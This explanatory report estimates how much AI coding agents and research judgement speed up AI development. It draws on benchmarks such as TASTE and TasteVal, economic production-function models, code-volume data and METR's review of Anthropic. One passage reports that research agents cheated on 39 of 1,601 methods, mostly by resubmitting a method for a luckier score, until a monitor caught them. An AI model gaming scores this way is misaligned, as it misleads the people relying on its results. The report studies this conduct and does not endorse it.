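The best-known form of this argument is the verifier's law, which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in July 2025. It holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei counted a task as easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and can check solutions quickly, in large numbers, and with a consistent, graded score. In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argued that machine learning automates what people can verify, whereas traditional software automated what they could specify.

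Neither version specifies how far open-ended skills will lag or whether the gap will widen. If it widens, a superhuman coder could arrive long before an AI system that can direct research. If it stays at a few months, a government would have much less time between the two. Another possible brake is slow change in people and organisations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but expect this slow change, more than any limit on what AI can do, to set the pace at which it transforms society.

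### Asking models to choose between proposals

Many researchers call research judgement "research taste", and several tests from 2025 and 2026 are named after it. Baig and colleagues published TASTE in August 2026 to test whether a model can identify which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred.

To build it, ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs to discuss their disagreements. Their first opinions were close to useless as an answer key, because Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. The recorded discussions partly explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, but in 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they weighed importance,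 novelty and feasibility differently.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the answer key on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a score must be about ten points away from 50% to be clearly different from guessing, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and narrowly. Baig and colleagues caution that the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

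Part of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed with the experts on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would have done better, so the model was probably making a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured whichever proposal answered the question more closely, although the instructions told them not to concentrate on that. Models did 17 points better on the same-question pairs when the prompt left out the question.

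The human standard is open to criticism too. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable gave each researcher 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal. The answer key records only which proposal researchers liked, since nobody carried out the projects to see which one succeeded.

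Researchers have also tried to find better measures of research judgement. *TastyBench*, from December 2025, asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Models close to the frontier were quite bad at this, but the test's creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models found the topics and general methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the real papers most on likelihood of success.

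A model with better judgement than people could also do badly on these tests, because all of them reward agreement with human researchers. *IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that this is not happening yet. Reviewers gave the lowest marks to the models' most unusual proposals, which should have impressed them if the models were spotting opportunities that people had missed.

### When agents can try 150 ideas

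Much AI research can be scored, for example by how well a model predicts unseen text, how much computing power it needs, or how often it lies on a test of honesty. Agents have started to beat experienced people at coming up with ideas for problems like these.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tested each method on a small model with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. A method counted only if it did not significantly damage the model's general abilities.

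Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents had an advantage because they could learn from each result and try again, while people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and differed only through measurement noise, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

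A second experiment tested judgement more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. On these problems, at least, expert advice about where to begin helped little, probably because a wrong start used up only half an hour of training. A company that can run more trials has less need for good judgement about which to run first.

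That reasoning fails when each trial takes a long time or when the score doesn't measure what matters. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only while a model works for days on its own, so each test would take far longer. Other failures have no benchmark yet, so agents have no score to improve. Of the 1,601 methods the agents produced, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. A monitor caught them, but the agents were not trying hard to hide what they did.

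Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The data raised that version's score on an audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model therefore did a large part of one job in building a stronger one, though people had decided which ten behaviours mattered.

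### Designing experiments without writing code

Neither of these approaches cleanly separates judgement from coding. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study wrote their own code, and the models that took TASTE ran no experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of judgement by having a separate agent do the coding. The model under test reads a problem and describes experiments in words. The coding agent, always Opus 4.8, runs them on one chip and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next until it has used 40 hours of chip time.

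In an example written to illustrate the tasks, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text from a messy pool about ten times as large that covers nine languages. The aim is for a small model trained on that selection to predict clean text well in every language, including Zulu, for which the pool has little data.

Twenty-four experts attempted the eight real tasks under the same rules, and the best attempt on each became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result, so a model that needs 10 hours of computing where the expert needs 20 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared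 with every 14 months before that.

On this evidence, AI was already better than strong researchers at one component of research judgement in October 2026, when the best coding agents still fell short of a superhuman coder. That contradicts the simple view that all of coding will be automated before any part of research judgement.

Because the tasks have a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding it on four of them. Models were told only that a score existed and had to build their own measure of progress. Their multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, it would set a model back about three months at the current rate of progress. An older model and a newer one lost a similar share, so there is no sign that the gap between clearly scored and vaguer work is growing. But the test was small, and people had still chosen every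 problem in it.

The models' research methods were less impressive. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new ideas in the 540 AI submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not require them. Models were also mediocre at predicting what an experiment would show. They had closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

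A company could use tasks like these for training as well as testing, since each one ends in a number, but training on them would be expensive. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for a chip, an attempt that uses all 40 hours costs $100, and a million attempts would cost $100 million. If a coding exercise took six minutes on the same chip, a million attempts would cost $250,000. Experimental judgement can therefore have a verifiable reward, but one that costs hundreds of times as much to collect as the reward for a short coding exercise. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that companies have not yet trained for experimental judgement directly and that the gains so far are a by-product of better general ability.

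### One skill or two?

The AI Futures Project treats coding and research judgement as two skills. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, and automating judgement lets it choose better experiments and learn more from each. In the project's model, the time from automated coding to an AI researcher as good as the best human depends on how much the automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's judgement already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that judgement improves. Beyond that point, better judgement can drive progress by itself, because faster coding helps less once a shortage of chips is holding up experiments.

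Thomas Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, uses a single quantity, the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. Kwa regards the early stages of research judgement as continuous with the planning that any long coding project requires, and leaves the later stages out. As a result, the model can forecast when AI R&D becomes almost fully automated, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. Kwa notes that progress could be much faster than the model predicts if superhuman judgement made AI development many times more efficient.

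Tests from 2026 suggest that AI models are improving at some parts of research judgement faster than others. Their ability to design experiments for problems with a score improved alongside their coding and may have overtaken it, which fits Kwa's view of the early stages. Judging which problems deserve attention seems to be a different skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE.

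The forecasts depend on which part of judgement one extrapolates. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August. The chance that better judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. TASTE provides little evidence for that assumption so far, although a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a gradual improvement.

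If this reading is right, agents would already have some research judgement by the time officials received a notice triggered by coding. A company's agents might by then design experiments better than its staff when the results can be scored, while people still chose which problems to work on.

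## Does faster coding make AI research faster?

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, with 50 spent coding and 50 spent reading, planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If an agent makes the coding 30 times faster, the coding takes 1.7 days and the rest still takes 50. The project finishes in 51.7 days, 1.94 times as fast as before. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup could never exceed a factor of 2, however fast the coding became.

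In general, if coding takes a share c of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − c + c/s) times as fast. The share matters much more than the speed. Increasing s from 30 to 300 in the example only raises the overall speedup from 1.94 to 1.99. But with s at 30, a project that was 80% coding would go 4.4 times as fast, and one that was 90% coding 7.7 times as fast.

Estimates of how much of AI researchers' work is coding are rough. Kwa asked around and estimated about half, with a lot of uncertainty. The share also depends on what counts as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland's broad definition gives a larger share than counting only the writing of code.

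### When researchers change how they work

The example assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, but people change the mix when one kind of work becomes much faster. A researcher who can produce code in almost no time can write five versions of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which is best, so the extra code replaces some of the thinking.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. The Cobb-Douglas version raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work have equal weights, output is the square root of the product of the code produced and the other work done. Staff then produce the most by continuing to spend half their time on coding, and coding 30 times faster multiplies their output by √30, or about 5.5.

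A more general version, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), has an exponent, ρ, that sets how easily one input can replace the other. It becomes Cobb-Douglas when ρ is 0 and approaches the strict bottleneck of the 100-day project as ρ falls towards minus infinity. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's model sets ρ at about −2 between tasks, which allows little substitution.

| Can code replace other work? | Best share of time to spend on coding afterwards | Output compared with before |
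|---|---|---|
| No (strict bottleneck) | 3% | 1.9 times |
| A little (CES, ρ = −2) | 9% | 2.4 times |
| Fairly well (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 5.5 times |

The same coding agent could therefore double a researcher's output or multiply it by more than five.

### Adding computing power

Experiments also need chips. Suppose agents raise a company's research labour tenfold while its computing power stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weights. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, research output rises to about 3.2 times its original level (10^0.5 × 1^0.5). Under a CES function with ρ = −1, where labour substitutes less easily for computing power, it rises to about 1.8 times (1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1)). Under a strict bottleneck, output is limited by the scarcer input, computing power, so it does not rise.

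The formulas diverge further as labour grows:

| Formula | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| CES, ρ = −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | About 100 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Strict bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row uses the AI Futures Project's median value for labour and computing power. The project avoids Cobb-Douglas because the formula implies that a company with a fixed staff could make unlimited progress with unlimited chips, which its forecasters find implausible. Kwa uses Cobb-Douglas, arguing that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period that matters. That is a fair reason to ignore the difference between the first two rows, but it does not help to choose between them and the lower two.

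In the strict case, a company whose chips can run 20 experiments a week runs 20 no matter how many agents write them. In practice, agents can get more out of the chips by stopping failing runs early, testing ideas at a smaller scale, or making the code more efficient. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would not speed up that much, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code is. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

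A company could also move to research that needs more thought and fewer chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists this as a reason progress might be faster than its calculations imply. But agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

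Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. In Kwa's simpler model, labour has between 12% and 35% of the combined weight. In a Cobb-Douglas function whose weights add up to 1, ten times as many workers would multiply output by only 1.3 to 2.2. Making each researcher faster should help more than hiring more researchers.

### Can labour replace chips?

The best-known attempt to measure this, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), produced two opposite results. The paper analyzes how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, staff and computing power are probably good substitutes.

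They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is 0 for a strict bottleneck, 0.5 when ρ is −1, and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Their first estimate was 2.58, meaning that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company buys about six times as much computing per employee. With that elasticity and equal weights on labour and computing, ten times the labour with the same amount of computing would multiply research output by about 4.6.

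The second estimate counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As models grew, an experiment close to the size of the largest model took more chips, so its cost rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. The estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value that indicates a strict bottleneck.

Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. They also had no records of how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. The estimates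 would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would if the size of the error changed over the decade.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests how AI companies could improve it. A company could randomly vary how much labour and computing power its teams get, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

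That survey would struggle to separate the middle cases, because doubling the researchers alone gives 1.41 times the output under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times under CES with ρ = −1, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the formulas better, but no manager has experienced that. Historical data have a similar weakness, since the formulas give fairly similar results for the changes companies have already seen but different results for the much larger changes that automation could bring.

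Cunningham and colleagues also calculated whether progress could keep accelerating without extra staff, chips or data. They estimate that it could if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model ability that combines many benchmarks, raised the company's research effort by at least 15%. Scores rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's research staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

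The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true average may be further below the threshold. But the gain per point has been growing, so an average over the whole period understates the gain from the latest models. Research can also speed up a great deal below the threshold, though it would not keep accelerating by itself.

### Inferring research speed from code volume

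Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's amended securities filing, reports that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September.

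Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. Assuming that coding took half of each person's time and that agents did not speed up any other work, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much.

The estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in volume would mean that each hour of coding had become at least 23 times as productive. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and a much smaller hourly gain would explain the same volume. The two effects nearly cancel out. Kwa ruled out a strict bottleneck because a researcher who spent no time coding could then at most double their other work, and would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

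The cancelling works only for rises close to eightfold. Running the same calculation on the later figure gives much more varied answers:

| Substitution between code and other work | Hourly coding speedup for 8 times the code | Research output | Hourly coding speedup for 45 times the code | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (ρ = −1) | 23 | 2.7 | 550 | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
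| Good (ρ = 0.5) | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12 |

Kwa had considered an hourly speedup above 23 implausible. If that limit still held in the third quarter, engineers would have had to spend about 98% of their time coding to produce 45 times as much. So either agents had passed the limit, or the extra lines of code were no longer comparable with the old ones. The first is possible now that one engineer can set many agents working at once.

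The timing makes the second explanation more likely to be at least partly right. By Kwa's reading of Anthropic's chart, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. It then rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. The June figure counts code merged into the company's codebase and the filing counts code contributed to it, so the two may also not cover the same code.

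The eightfold figure may overstate the increase in useful code, because a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than one in 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, and Kwa's formula then gives 2.1 instead of 2.8.

Some code also does little for research. Anthropic says Claude now does work that staff would never have done by hand, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work can be useful without speeding up the next model's arrival by four years. One of Kwa's colleagues guessed that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little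 value. Those guesses would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, or 1.6 times as much research.

Kwa replied that wordiness could not explain most of the growth in code volume, because agents were already writing most of the code when volume was only 2.5 times the old level. Even assuming that agents speed up routine code much more than critical code, for example 27 times versus 3 times, Kwa's estimate was still above 2 before any correction for wordiness. People may also write too much code because it has become more enjoyable, or because managers can see how much they write. Anthropic says that it does not reward staff for lines of code, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. After allowing for the objections, Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

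That figure measures only researchers' speed, and AI progress also depends on chips. Kwa used a rule of thumb in which the pace of R&D rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 when computing power is fixed. By that rule, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes R&D 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of R&D requires researchers to be 3.5 times as fast. The Cobb-Douglas result for the third quarter, 6.7, would make R&D 2.8 times as fast. That is higher than the rough doubling METR estimated at Anthropic in October, which is another sign that the latest code figures overstate the gain.

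By Anthropic's own account, Claude also leads a smaller share of the company's AI R&D work than it writes of the code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the 26 percent figure in September, when Claude wrote more than nine-tenths of the code.

### What happened to developers elsewhere

Two large studies of ordinary software work can track more than how many lines of code were merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged. The company gave staff unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

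The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times the earlier rate. Comparing each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same months gave a smaller figure of 1.46 times, the study's preferred estimate. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI and more as they used it longer.

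He and colleagues looked for signs that staff were gaming the target. The typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61, so people were not just splitting work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. These checks did not measure the added code's value to the business.

Much of the extra work went to reviewers. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on one of the AI tools rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Anthropic has already reported a similar strain on its own reviewers.

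In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The gap between code written and software released is clearest for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

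The researchers explain the pattern with a chain of stages in which people still review the code, test it and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (ρ = −3) between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which makes AI's output a poor substitute for that effort. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but total use did not. Part of the drop from 180% to 30% comes from the design of the tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish software directly.

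*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found a similar gap in public data. Commits credited to an AI tool rose almost 20-fold in the year to September 2026. After coding agents arrived in early 2025, growth in new packages reached 23% on PyPI and 123% on crates.io, two libraries of shared code. The data do not show how many of the new packages were usable software.

If the elasticity inside Anthropic were 0.25, then by Kwa's method an hour of coding would have to be about 270 times as productive to explain even the eightfold figure. The two results are hard to reconcile unless much of the new code has little value or research code faces fewer obstacles than commercial software. The second explanation is plausible, since a script for one experiment may need little polish and no release or customers. But experiments, unlike phone apps, still have to wait for chips.

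### How much a superhuman coder would add

As a rough forecast, an agent that only makes coding 30 times faster would make researchers 1.9 to 5.5 times as fast if coding was half of their work. The range depends on how well code can replace other work. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 and no extra chips, AI R&D would then become 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. Under a strict shortage of chips, it would not speed up at all.

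To double the pace of research, coding would need to have been about 74% of the work if code can't replace anything else, or only 37% under Cobb-Douglas. Both shares are plausible for an AI company, especially if coding includes looking after experiments, so coding skill alone could double the pace but can't be relied on to do so. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of a fivefold speedup is harder to reach. Even if coding became 100 times faster, as they expected, it would need to have been 96% of the work if code can't replace anything else, or 64% under Cobb-Douglas.

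Choosing experiments better would add to this speedup by saving computing power. If the 2.3-fold saving that Jaffe and Sherburn measured held for all of a company's experiments, the company would in effect have 2.3 times as many chips. With the remaining exponent of 0.45 on computing power, the forecast range would rise from 1.4–2.5 to 2.1–3.7. A company whose agents chose experiments this well could double its pace of research with a coder that was good but well short of superhuman, and a test of coding alone would not detect the cause.

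## What did outside investigators find inside Anthropic?

METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw internal company records. On 5 November they published their conclusion that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The company still needed its engineers and researchers.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

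The outside team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, along with forecasts for a future model.

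METR worked from documents and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

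Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it access and let it use their models for free. METR had other possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access.

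However, the investigators don't seem to have just confirmed what they already believed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is a score that METR calls AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions combine results from many benchmarks. They estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the known results. A simple average would mislead, because no model has taken every test and some tests are much harder than others.

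In the simplest form of this method, a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model that scores 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 2, so it should score about 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 3. Researchers can therefore place two models on one scale even if they have few tests in common. Anthropic's version includes many of its own benchmarks, so its scores do not match Epoch's public ones.

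METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. But the scores of newer internal models kept rising at the faster rate.

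| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, drawing also on unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

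The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty. That assumption can change the answer a great deal, because nobody can measure a new benchmark's difficulty directly.

Suppose models took two years to progress from mastering easy tasks to mastering medium ones, and one more year to master hard ones. If medium tasks are 10 points harder than easy ones, models first improved by 5 points a year. If hard tasks are another 10 points harder, the pace then doubled to 10 points a year. But if they are only 5.5 points harder, the pace rose to just 1.1 times what it was, and if they are 14.5 points harder, it nearly tripled. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

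METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its figure would be the better guide. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the 1.9, because the calculation divides by the earlier rate.

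Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Under the formula above, a rise from 97% to 99% counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 75%. A few questions with wrong answer keys could hide or exaggerate the first of these gains. All these scores come from well-specified tasks with results a grader can check. METR considers the link between such scores and wider real-world ability uncertain, so a doubled pace on the index doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving twice as fast at choosing research problems.

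### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain.

If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it.

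Staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

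METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is hard to know how well they match what a research manager would say. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. People still led about three-quarters of the work in the summer when METR was measuring the acceleration.

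### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Without the forecasts and bottleneck analysis, the public cannot judge how long the faster pace might last. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The most likely candidate is a shortage of chips for experiments, but outsiders who expect this to slow progress have no data with which to challenge METR's finding. The published report also gives no figures for the separate stages of training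 a model, so readers can't tell where AI helped most.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. A description of which training methods improved most, and by how much, would indeed be useful to a competitor. But that is no reason to withhold the same evidence from an official bound to secrecy.

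### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, calculates how much in three steps.

In this calculation, overall capability is the product of two sources of progress, the computing power used in training and what Anthropic has called compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gets more out of the same chips. For example, a training method that reaches the same result with half the computing power is a multiplier of 2.

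Only the multipliers respond to faster research, so they have to supply all the extra progress. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace turns a ninefold annual gain into an 81-fold one. Computing power still supplies its usual factor of 3, so the multipliers have to supply 27 instead of 3. That is three years' normal improvement in one year, so work on methods has to go three times as fast. If methods normally supplied two-thirds of the progress instead of half, the work would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

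Cotra then converts the speedup in methods research into a speedup for researchers. Discoveries require experiments as well as people, and the supply of chips for experiments has not grown any faster. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula and assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore have to become 4 to 9 times faster, the square of the gain in methods research.

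The last step accounts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose research effort had to double every year just to keep the old pace, and hiring and new chips supplied that doubling. A company moving twice as fast gets through two years' worth of ideas in one, so its effort has to quadruple each year. Hiring and chips still supply only one doubling, so AI has to supply the other each year. Anthropic had been moving faster for several months, so Cotra puts the speedup needed by November at perhaps 10 times.

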